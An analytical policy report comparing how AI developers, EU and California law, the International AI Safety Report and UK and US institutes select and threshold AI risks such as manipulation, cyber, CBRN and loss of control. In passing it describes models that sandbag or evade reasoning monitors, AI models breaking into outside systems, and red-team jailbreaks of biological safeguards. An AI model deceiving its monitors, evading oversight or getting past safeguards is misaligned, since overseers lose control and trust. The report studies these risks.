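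A company that lists a threat can still handle it worse than one that doesn't list it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried to persuade in 35% of cases on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases, although neither company had a threshold for persuasion in its main framework.

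The experiment measured whether models were willing to write propaganda, while Google's threshold concerns ability, so the results do not contradict Google's own. A model may agree to write propaganda and write it badly. But a propagandist needs a model that is both able and willing, and in this experiment the company without a threshold had done better at limiting willingness.

### The European list

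Google DeepMind may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. The final European code appeared in July 2025, two months before the company's new framework, and "harmful manipulation" is the code's term. In the new framework, the company also promised to review yearly whether the framework was adequate for managing "systemic risk", a phrase from the EU's AI Act. Flynn and colleagues credit research and do not mention the code. The dates cannot show whether the code, the research or both led to the change.

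Every signatory of the code must assess four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it published in May 2026 to meet its duties in Europe and California, describes them as follows:

- cyber offence: large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model makes easier to carry out or more damaging;
- CBRN: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials;
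- harmful manipulation: the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate opinion;
- loss of control: people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

This list would cover the bank-run gang. Its calls are a coordinated attempt to distort how savers behave, and the category applies whether the target is an election or a bank. The code would not determine whether the danger is large enough to matter, but it would give a signatory a heading under which to consider it.

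Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. This duty addresses a weakness, since Stelling and colleagues found that most developers promised almost nothing of the kind in their frameworks. OpenAI had made such a promise in 2023, when it called its list of tracked risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to searching continually for "unknown unknowns". It dropped that explicit commitment in 2025. Zvi objected that revising a framework once a danger becomes known is no substitute for preparing for dangers that nobody has named.

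So far the legal duty has not visibly lengthened OpenAI's list. The company describes "structured processes" for identifying risks, and these have produced exactly the four categories that the code makes compulsory. Those four may cover every risk that is serious enough, but OpenAI has not published which other risks it considered or why it rejected them, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it searched.

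When a list is compulsory, whoever writes it decides which capabilities count, instead of the developer. Independent experts led the drafting of the code for the European Commission. AI companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts, so the companies could argue over the rules that would bind them. In April 2025, the month OpenAI dropped persuasion, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had turned compulsory testing for disinformation and harm to democracy into something companies could merely consider, according to Goldman and Kahn.

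The complaint is evidence that the scope of compulsory testing was disputed during the drafting, but not that developers asked for the change. The drafters could have made it for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the tests. The final code does make testing for harmful manipulation compulsory, and OpenAI reads that category as including attempts to undermine democratic processes, so the subject is still covered.

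### Fifty deaths in a single incident

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 instead lets developers design their own ways of managing risk, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence so that government bodies can check their claims. The law is partly a means of collecting information for later policy. It does, however, define "catastrophic risk" in advance.

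A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, or other unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
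- a model's evasion of control by its developer or user.

California's thresholds are far below OpenAI's, which are thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times as high as California's for casualties and 200 times as high for damage. An unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under California's law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

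The single-incident condition then excludes many harms that would otherwise meet the low thresholds. In the AI-enabled fraud example from the comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, criminals steal $10,000 from each of two million people. The total of $20 billion is twenty times California's threshold, but each theft is a hundred thousand times too small. A hundred separate cyberattacks that cost $50 million each would also be excluded, even though they add up to $5 billion.

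Much depends on what a court or regulator would treat as one incident. Malware that spread to a hundred companies overnight might well count, but a year of unconnected attacks by different gangs would not, however much the same model helped them all. Drawing the line here is practical because, after a single disaster, investigators have a date, a set of victims and some hope of establishing what the model contributed. With a general rise in fraud, it is much harder to tell how much is due to AI and which developer's AI was involved.

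Manipulation mostly falls outside California's definition. A campaign that swung a national election might kill nobody and destroy no property. The bank run could cost more than $1 billion in one incident, but people direct the gang's calls, and the law does not list manipulating savers in itself. California's law alone would therefore have given OpenAI little reason to put persuasion back on a list, and the pressure to do so came from Europe.

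### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The company therefore had two lists in force. Harmful manipulation was on the list the law required, but persuasion was still missing from the one OpenAI had written for its own purposes.

This comparison is about as close as the public record comes to an experiment on the law's effect. OpenAI describes the origin of both lists in nearly the same words, as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside advice. Yet it left persuasion off the April 2025 list and included manipulation in the May 2026 one. The code's requirement would easily explain the difference, and OpenAI reports no new finding about persuasion that would.

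The law had less effect on the thresholds at which OpenAI acts. The new document sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 largely repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 largely repeats Critical. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk now includes harm on the scale set in California's law, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but OpenAI still uses thresholds it wrote with thousands of deaths in mind.

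The difference between the two levels of harm may not matter for biology. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen could lead to 50 deaths or 5,000, and the same threshold would work for both. The difference matters more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's Tier 2 requires a model to remove existing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model below that threshold might still contribute to an attack that cost $1 billion. OpenAI does not explain why the two levels of harm should have the same threshold.

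The new document adds more on loss of control. In the Preparedness Framework, sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication are Research Categories without tiers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers that combine a model's autonomy with its ability to deceive. A Tier 2 model, for example, roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI warns that these tiers are exploratory, apart from the part about AI self-improvement, and may change substantially.

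The CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological threats by name, but both of its higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI again gives secrecy as the reason and promises more research.

Harmful manipulation has no published tiers. OpenAI estimates how likely and severe the other three risks are, but it is still in the early stages of working out a method for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory because the field is so new. It also believes that many manipulation risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than by evaluating models before release.

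OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. The tiers for cyberattacks give a reader some idea of where that level might be, but there are no tiers for manipulation. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but on manipulation OpenAI has made no specific promise about release that it could break.

For European purposes, the document is only the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework. OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" for manipulation is subject to further research, but no tier appears on the page. The phrase may be loose drafting, or the fuller framework may contain a tier that the public cannot see.

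A member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that OpenAI and Anthropic did not need separate frameworks to comply with the law, and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single one. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation is in the same policy that governs all its release decisions on severe risks, while OpenAI could use a separate document to satisfy the law without reconsidering its judgement that persuasion is not among the most serious dangers.

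### Formal compliance or a sound view?

OpenAI has good reasons to prefer monitoring. Much of the danger of an influence operation depends on factors outside the model, such as the number of fake accounts, the choice of audience and the timing. A laboratory test of one conversation misses these, while a company that watches its own service may notice fifty accounts asking for versions of the same false story. If the harm builds slowly, the company has time to close the accounts. OpenAI already held this view in April 2025, when it moved persuasion to its usage rules and investigations, so it did not invent the argument to get around the code.

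But monitoring works only where the company can see how its model is used. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, or a developer has published them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model unobserved. Monitoring also begins after the decision to release, so it gives OpenAI no reason to hold back a model that proves able to do what the 2023 framework described as Critical. Closing accounts afterwards would help least with such a model.

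A company can use both testing and monitoring. OpenAI tests its models for cyber capabilities before release and watches for hackers afterwards. A persuasion test could improve monitoring, because investigators would know whether a new model was much more dangerous than the last and, if so, could watch it more closely.

The newness of the field is a weaker excuse, because most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory and OpenAI published them anyway. It could have reprinted its four persuasion levels from 2023 with a warning that they were provisional. Google DeepMind attached such a warning to its threshold and then tested models against it. OpenAI says that "many" of the risks are best handled by monitoring, which implies that some are not, but it has not named those risks or explained how it will deal with them.

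On the published evidence, OpenAI is probably right about where to catch most of today's influence operations, but its entry for manipulation is still little more than formal compliance. Its position in May 2026 was essentially the same as in April 2025, under a new heading. Kowal and colleagues' results suggest that its models refuse many requests for extreme persuasion. But those refusals come from training that OpenAI chose to do, and it could relax them without breaching any published limit.

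The law has made it harder for OpenAI to drop the subject again. In 2025 it needed only one paragraph and its own approval. Now it has to review the *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year. It has promised to put material changes before a committee of its foundation's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and to publish them with reasons within 30 days. As long as it relies on the European code, it also has to keep assessing manipulation in some form. The EU's AI Office receives the fuller framework, so it is better placed than the public to find out whether that assessment includes a level at which OpenAI would hold a model back, and to ask for one if it does not.

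## Do assessments written by or with outside experts cover more threats?

Independent experts led the drafting of the European code, and its list includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own. The effect of outside experts is less clear in other assessments. Six developers writing together, with some outside advice, agreed on three areas of danger and left out manipulation and fraud. An international panel of more than 100 experts covered far more, including job losses and fake sexual images, but nobody has to act on its report. The British and American government institutes have narrowed their work towards national security, and they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

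### The industry's common list

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of how its members choose threats. The paper does not discuss the Forum's funding, but the members had a clear stake in the subject because all six develop AI and had already made these choices in their own published frameworks.

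It concluded that safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- AI adds to the danger, beyond what existing tools such as search engines already make possible.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for example costing tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible path leads to extreme harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

These are close to the five tests OpenAI had adopted two months earlier, but they leave out the requirement that a risk be measurable. The Forum also sets a lower threshold for damage. The hypothetical fraud that costs $20 billion a year would meet that threshold but still fail the test for speed. A lower damage threshold is therefore not enough to include a harm that builds up slowly.

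The Forum found an emerging consensus on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomous behavior", which covers models that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. The consensus was loose, since the Forum says only that each member's framework included risks in at least two of the three. OpenAI had just dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind had not yet added manipulation, so a survey of members was unlikely to identify either risk.

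The Forum also argues that countries generally recognise the risks in these frameworks, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. That makes agreement easier. For example, almost every government opposes nerve gas, but governments disagree about where political persuasion becomes manipulation. Harms that countries disagree about can still be serious, however.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the four features to decide whether newly discovered risks belong in a framework. This is somewhat circular, because the same features are used to justify special treatment for the risks companies have already chosen. A threat unlike those risks therefore has to meet criteria modelled on them.

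Outsiders contributed, but the Forum gives them no power over the result. It describes threat modelling as work shared among developers, independent researchers and specialists, who meet in workshops and act out possible attacks. It ends the paper by inviting comments by email, but the companies decide what to do about any objections.

### How a shared threshold spreads

A month earlier, the Forum had published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes a threshold that all six members used in some form. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. A footnote mentions discussions with people from universities, industry and government, but does not name the participants or record any disagreements.

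The companies' versions differed in ways that could change an assessment's result. Anthropic compared its model with the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. OpenAI compared its model with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time of the assessment. If publicly available tools keep improving, a new model may add little to them and stay below Amazon's threshold, yet be far more useful than anything an attacker had in 2021. The Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge for themselves how much help is "significant".

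The Forum's members fully agreed only on the danger from people with little skill. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had further thresholds, including some for models that help trained experts create new and more dangerous weapons. The Forum reported these and said they might be important, but left them out of the common threshold. A consensus statement tends to omit threats that only some members take seriously. A new developer that copied only the common threshold would prepare for an amateur with a known pathogen but could overlook a skilled team designing a new one.

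A common threshold also lets specialists build tests that several companies can use. The Forum suggests five abilities to test, from generating ideas for a biological threat to carrying out biological research without human help.

Government testers now work on the same question. Britain's AI Security Institute assesses models against the developers' own thresholds and runs other tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In one of its studies, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those using advanced models as for those with only the internet. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra help a model gives, according to its website.

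The companies' thresholds covered amateurs with pathogens before the Forum did, and governments have their own reasons to worry about them. Existing tests also help a threshold become a norm, because using them costs less than building new ones, both for the company that paid for them and for other producers.

### A broader report without thresholds

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development policy. The UK institute helps run the report's secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, and more than 30 other writers had full discretion over the content. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback.

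The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 18 companies that reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed it. The writers considered all the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate, so a developer could object to a passage but not veto it. The acknowledgements do not include what any reviewer asked for, so we cannot tell from them how much the companies influenced the text.

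The report covers eight risks. Three are familiar from developers' lists: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Manipulation, the fourth, is on only a few of those lists. The other four are mostly absent from them:

- Criminals use generated content for fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. The chair's office, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), cites a study of 20 popular "nudify" apps, of which 19 specialised in simulating the undressing of women.
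- AI systems are unreliable. They invent information and write faulty code, and people have less chance to catch a mistake when a system acts by itself.
- AI may replace workers. Evidence published before December 2025 showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for people early in their careers in exposed occupations such as writing.
- People may lose some of their ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. Tens of millions of people use companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people.

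The invented gang that starts a bank run would fit under either crime or manipulation. Lost jobs and loneliness would be unlikely to qualify under the Forum's rule, because they develop gradually and people have time to respond. Bengio and colleagues could include them partly because their report is meant to survey evidence for policymakers, and it doesn't recommend specific policies or set thresholds. They needed only enough evidence for a chapter, whereas a developer that lists a threat may have to build a test and delay a product.

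For the same reason, including a threat in the report matters less than placing it in a developer's top category. The report can still help a legislator who wants to regulate companion apps or a researcher looking for a neglected subject.

The report lists more threats than the developers do but leaves out some of theirs. It has no chapter on nuclear or radiological weapons. It mainly discusses how automating AI research could speed up progress, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both treat this automation as a danger in itself and set a threshold for it.

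The report has also become narrower. The January 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the new scope complements other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. The writers had no model to release, so a list of threats can be shortened for reasons other than a developer's commercial interest.

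### Governments turn to national security

In February 2025 the British government changed its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents this as stronger protection against crime and threats to national security. The government also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

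Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that bias, discrimination and privacy violations are well-established harms. He told Fortune (2025) that the government had promised to tackle a whole range of harms through its own institute, and that it was unclear who would now do this.

His objection is also relevant to the international report, whose expert panel dropped bias a year later because it is not mainly a problem of frontier AI. The institute's reason was that bias is not mainly a security problem. Each decision is reasonable if somebody else works on bias, but the bodies with the most expertise in testing advanced AI may all leave it to others.

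The British remit is still broader than most developers' lists in some respects. The $20 billion fraud fits within the criminal misuse team's remit, although the institute's first trends report has no section on fraud. That report draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems and covers persuasion, emotional dependence and AI agents in finance. It leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects" because the institute concentrates on social effects closely tied to what models can do.

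To test persuasion, UK AISI measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked to different models. Larger models persuaded people more, but additional training made a bigger difference than size. Smaller open-source models trained to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. A developer that assesses only its own newest model could miss this danger, because a propagandist could modify somebody else's older, cheaper model.

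The institute also looked for harm outside the laboratory. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, chatbots and ordinary internet searches had almost the same effect on political knowledge, and both reduced belief in misinformation. This evidence gives some support to OpenAI's doubts about how severe the threat from persuasion is today. But the institute reached its view by running experiments, and it plans to keep monitoring the threat as models improve.

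The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 its parent agency, NIST, described plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI for hidden backdoors and malign influence.

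The international panel prioritises "emerging" subjects, where the evidence is thin, whereas CAISSI prioritises risks that are already "demonstrable". Loss of control fits the panel's criterion better, though real break-ins by AI models during 2026 have made parts of that risk easier to demonstrate.

CAISI also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty could influence its choices, because it gives the agency an interest close to the developers' own, even though it sells nothing. Britain's ministers also wanted economic growth from AI, and they announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI opportunities at the same time as the institute's new name.

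The table compares what the four producers cover. The US centre's column shows the threats named in its remit, but the centre may also test for others.

| Threat | Industry consensus (2025) | International report (2026) | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | No chapter | Not in trends report | Not named |
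| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Foreign influence only |
| Fraud and other crime | No | Yes | In remit | Not named |
| Emotional dependence | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Effects on jobs | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| Bias | No | Dropped in 2026 | Dropped in 2025 | Not named |

### Does breadth cost depth?

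With a fixed budget, an assessment that covers more threats covers each in less depth. The international report has five to eight pages on each of its eight risks. It covers the whole field of manipulation in seven pages, while Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has about fifteen on manipulation by that one model. A government adviser can learn from the international report's chapter why manipulation matters, but a developer could not use it to decide whether its next model is safe to release.

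UK AISI has evidence that concentrating on one threat can improve protection against it. Its staff posed as attackers and tried to get dangerous biological information from two leading systems released six months apart. They succeeded in 10 minutes with the earlier system, using a publicly known trick, but needed more than seven hours and a new method of attack for the later one. Between the two releases, several developers added layers of protection against biological misuse.

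This supports Anthropic's case for a short list. But the same staff often found it much easier to break safeguards against other kinds of misuse, which shows what happens to threats that get less attention. Developers' priorities only partly explain this difference. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a biological weapon, so a company can block those requests without inconveniencing many customers. Harmful requests for persuasive writing or computer code are much harder to separate from innocent ones.

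The British institute has enough money to cover a range of threats and run original experiments. Its chemistry and biology tests each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, with specialists' scores for comparison, and its staff checked some of the models' instructions in a real laboratory. CAISI has $10 million a year. The British institute has about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), or almost six times as much, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Whether a public body can add a threat to its assessments depends partly on whether a government will pay for another team.

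### When the evidence belongs to the developer

For some threats, developers hold most of the evidence that outside authors need. Bengio and colleagues note that companies know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they met and how the model performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private, perhaps for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets or making their models more secure. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use.

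Outside experts depend most on developers for evidence about the threats already on developers' lists. For cyberattacks, the international report draws on security analyses by AI companies. For biological weapons, an important part of its evidence is that several developers tested their own models and could not rule out that the models would help novices. Evidence about jobs, companion apps and fake sexual images is easier to get without a developer's help, since employers, users and victims can supply it. Outside authors can therefore add most where the harm is visible outside the company. For a threat that appears only in private tests, even fully independent authors may have to rely on the developer's account.

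Direct testing reduces this problem, but developers still control access. The British institute tests the model versions that companies give it, sometimes before release. It often cannot train them further, as a determined attacker might, and warns that it may be underestimating what they can do. For its persuasion study, it had to use outside estimates of how large the companies' models were.

CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. In spring 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which is better access than the public has because safeguards can hide what a model can do. But because the agreements are voluntary, a company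 that disliked a new kind of test could withhold its model, which gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Readers of the public results learn less than the testers. UK AISI does not name the companies or models behind its results, because it wants to show trends rather than rank developers. A customer can learn that one system withstood testing for minutes and another for hours, but cannot identify either system. The institute also withholds some details of its tests to prevent misuse, and says its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and research objectives. Some secrecy is sensible when the subject is weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute has overlooked a threat.

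In the United States, the government imposed the restriction. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. The centre still issues guidance, including the draft on uplift, and its website features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June.

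Politicians can choose what a tester examines even when it is independent of developers. The White House has also moved closer to the centre's work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move there. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice saw a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and said it was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

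Government testing can still change a developer's judgement, as the British institute's hacking challenge did at Anthropic. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents accompanying their recent models, both list weaknesses that the institute found but none that CAISSI found. These findings affected how the companies rated or protected against dangers they were already examining, but the institute could not make Anthropic add cyberattacks to its core list.

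In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), UK AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements and wants to develop best practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards. Working this way may preserve the access it needs to find new dangers, but developers will still decide whether to add those dangers to their own lists.

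## How do assessments treat harm that has already been observed?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe real misuse of their models in reports that are separate from their safety frameworks. These reports cover frauds, propaganda campaigns and surveillance schemes that the companies found on their own services, and most such threats are missing from the frameworks' core lists. The companies respond to observed harm by closing accounts, strengthening safeguards and writing new tests. But neither company added a threat to its core list between February and November 2026, a period in which their own models broke into outside systems.

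### The latest misuse reports

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, contained ten cases. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers both scams and influence operations. Two later reports from that year, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October), cover only influence operations.

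*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat intelligence report of 10 September, is much broader in scope. Some of the case numbers in the table come from press summaries of the report in The Tribune (*Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*), ETV Bharat (*Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse*, 2026) and CNA (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

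| Report | Who misused the models | Kinds of misuse | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Scammers and covert influence networks, at least one of them Chinese | Scams, "virtual targeting", influence operations | 7 named operations |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Users probably based in China | Influence operations about AI policy in the US | 2 clusters of accounts |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Operators from Russia and Iran | Influence operations | 2 |
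| Anthropic, September 2026 | Suspected state-backed groups, criminals, propaganda networks, spyware vendors, politically driven groups, rival AI companies | Cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, copying of its models | Include 9 of surveillance, 6 of conventional weapons, 5 of biological misuse and copying by 7 laboratories |

Some of the cases are serious. The Tribune reports that a group in Yemen used Claude in place of guidance engineers while developing missile software, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. OpenAI's Russian case involved a fake research centre that tried to damage Ukraine's image in Latin America. Its local staff seem not to have known who was behind it. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, OpenAI gave the campaign the second-highest rating on an impact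 scale that researchers had developed. No operation in OpenAI's earlier reports had been rated that high. OpenAI had evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

### Why the cases are a poor guide to frequency

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. That makes sense in a report meant to alert people to new dangers, but its nine surveillance cases and six weapons cases don't show that surveillance is the more common misuse.

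Unknown detection rates make the comparison harder still. Suppose Anthropic published every case it found, but caught 60% of surveillance operations and only 10% of weapons projects. Nine published surveillance cases would then represent 15 real ones, and six weapons cases would represent 60, so weapons projects would be four times as common. Nobody outside the company knows the detection rates, and the company probably doesn't either, because it can't count the cases it missed.

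Deciding what to count as misuse can also be difficult. Some of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, possibly with state support, and the company could not always tell whether their research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way". The five biological cases may therefore include harmless research, and the company may have passed over harmful projects.

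A company can observe only the use of its own service, so a propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer will not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports. Even when an operation does use ChatGPT, OpenAI may see only part of it. OpenAI could not corroborate everything the Russian operators claimed in their internal reports, and it found that they had asked its models for incidents they had no part in but could take credit for.

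The companies rarely give a total against which to judge their cases. OpenAI's figure of 40 networks includes only those it disrupted and reported, not all those it detected or suspected. In October 2026 it did not disclose how many accounts the two operations had used. The number of accounts would be a poor measure of harm anyway. For example, two linked units in Iran used 16 Claude accounts and claimed to have watched or profiled 6,388 people in a year.

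The companies also have a stake in some of the subjects they report on. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's June report were trying to influence American opinion about AI, including opinion about the construction of data centres, which OpenAI needs. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that the findings would strengthen claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Anthropic lists "illicit distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers, alongside biological misuse as one of seven areas of harm, though the main victim is Anthropic itself. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Both companies may be right about the facts, but outsiders cannot know whether they would have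 given the same space to an equally large operation that did not affect their business.

### Selective reporting in commercial cybersecurity

Cybersecurity firms have published reports on hackers for much longer than AI developers have on misuse, and researchers have studied how the firms select their cases. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) assembled a dataset of public reports by security firms and independent research centres. They also wrote three case studies tracing the reporting on hacking aimed at civil society groups, such as charities and human rights campaigners.

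Maschmeyer and colleagues describe two stages of selection. A firm investigates only some of the threats that exist, and then publishes only some of what it finds. They expected firms to favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims at both stages, because civil society groups can't afford expensive protection and so are not promising customers. Their data confirmed that firms neglected threats to these groups. They concluded that commercial interest produces a systematic bias, and that the reports function as advertising as much as intelligence. Scholars and governments who rely on the reports get a distorted picture of cyber conflict.

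Nobody has a complete list of cyberattacks, so the study could only compare some published reports with others. Any attempt to repeat it for AI would have the same weakness. The independent centres also choose their subjects. Deibert directs one of them, Citizen Lab, which specialises in attacks on civil society. A difference between the two groups of reports shows that at least one group is selective, but not what share of all attacks target civil society.

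The two stages of selection also apply to AI developers, which detect only some misuse and publish only some of what they detect. They probably also prefer sophisticated cases. Maschmeyer and colleagues, quoted by SecureWorld, warn against assuming that a more technically advanced threat is more serious. Anthropic's preference for "notable and novel" cases encourages that assumption. A clever new romance scam is likely to get a case study, while ten thousand routine ones are not, even though the routine ones may do more damage.

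AI developers, however, differ from security firms in both what they see and what they gain commercially by reporting it. A security firm sees what happens to the customers it protects, so it learns little about victims who can't pay, while an AI developer sees what the attacker types, whoever the victim is. Anthropic's report can therefore include spying on Uyghurs, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and Iranian dissidents, the kinds of people whom the security firms neglected. A security firm also gains customers when a threat looks frightening, whereas an AI developer that reports misuse is admitting that somebody used its product to do harm. That could embarrass the company, or suggest that it is vigilant and its models are powerful. The study therefore gives good reason to expect selective reporting from AI developers, but it isn't a basis for predicting which harms they will leave out.

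Outsiders also have less evidence to compare with AI developers' reports than with security firms' reports. An independent centre can examine a hacked phone without a security firm's help, but it can't read the conversations on which Anthropic and OpenAI base their reports. Databases of incidents compiled from news and court records are a partial substitute.

### Misuse on one list, catastrophe on the other

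Of the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report, only biological misuse corresponds to one of the four threats that the company's Risk Reports must cover. The operations in OpenAI's three reports from 2026 are mainly scams and influence operations, neither of which is a Tracked Category.

Much of the gap exists because the two kinds of document have different purposes. A misuse report describes what people have done with existing models, while a safety framework is a plan for the worst that a future model could do. A company that waited for an AI-assisted pandemic before listing biological weapons would be far too late. But it can respond to a romance scam by closing the account, and doesn't need a rule that stops it from developing its next model.

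Conventional weapons are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Anthropic described people who use Claude to develop software for missiles, armed drones and bombs as a new category of threat actor. Klein told CNA that the models would not have been as good at this work a year earlier. A long-range missile can kill many people, so the threat might meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. It is less clear whether it would count as "net new". Armed groups had missiles long before 2021, but a group that could now build one without guidance engineers would be doing something new. Neither company includes conventional weapons on its core list.

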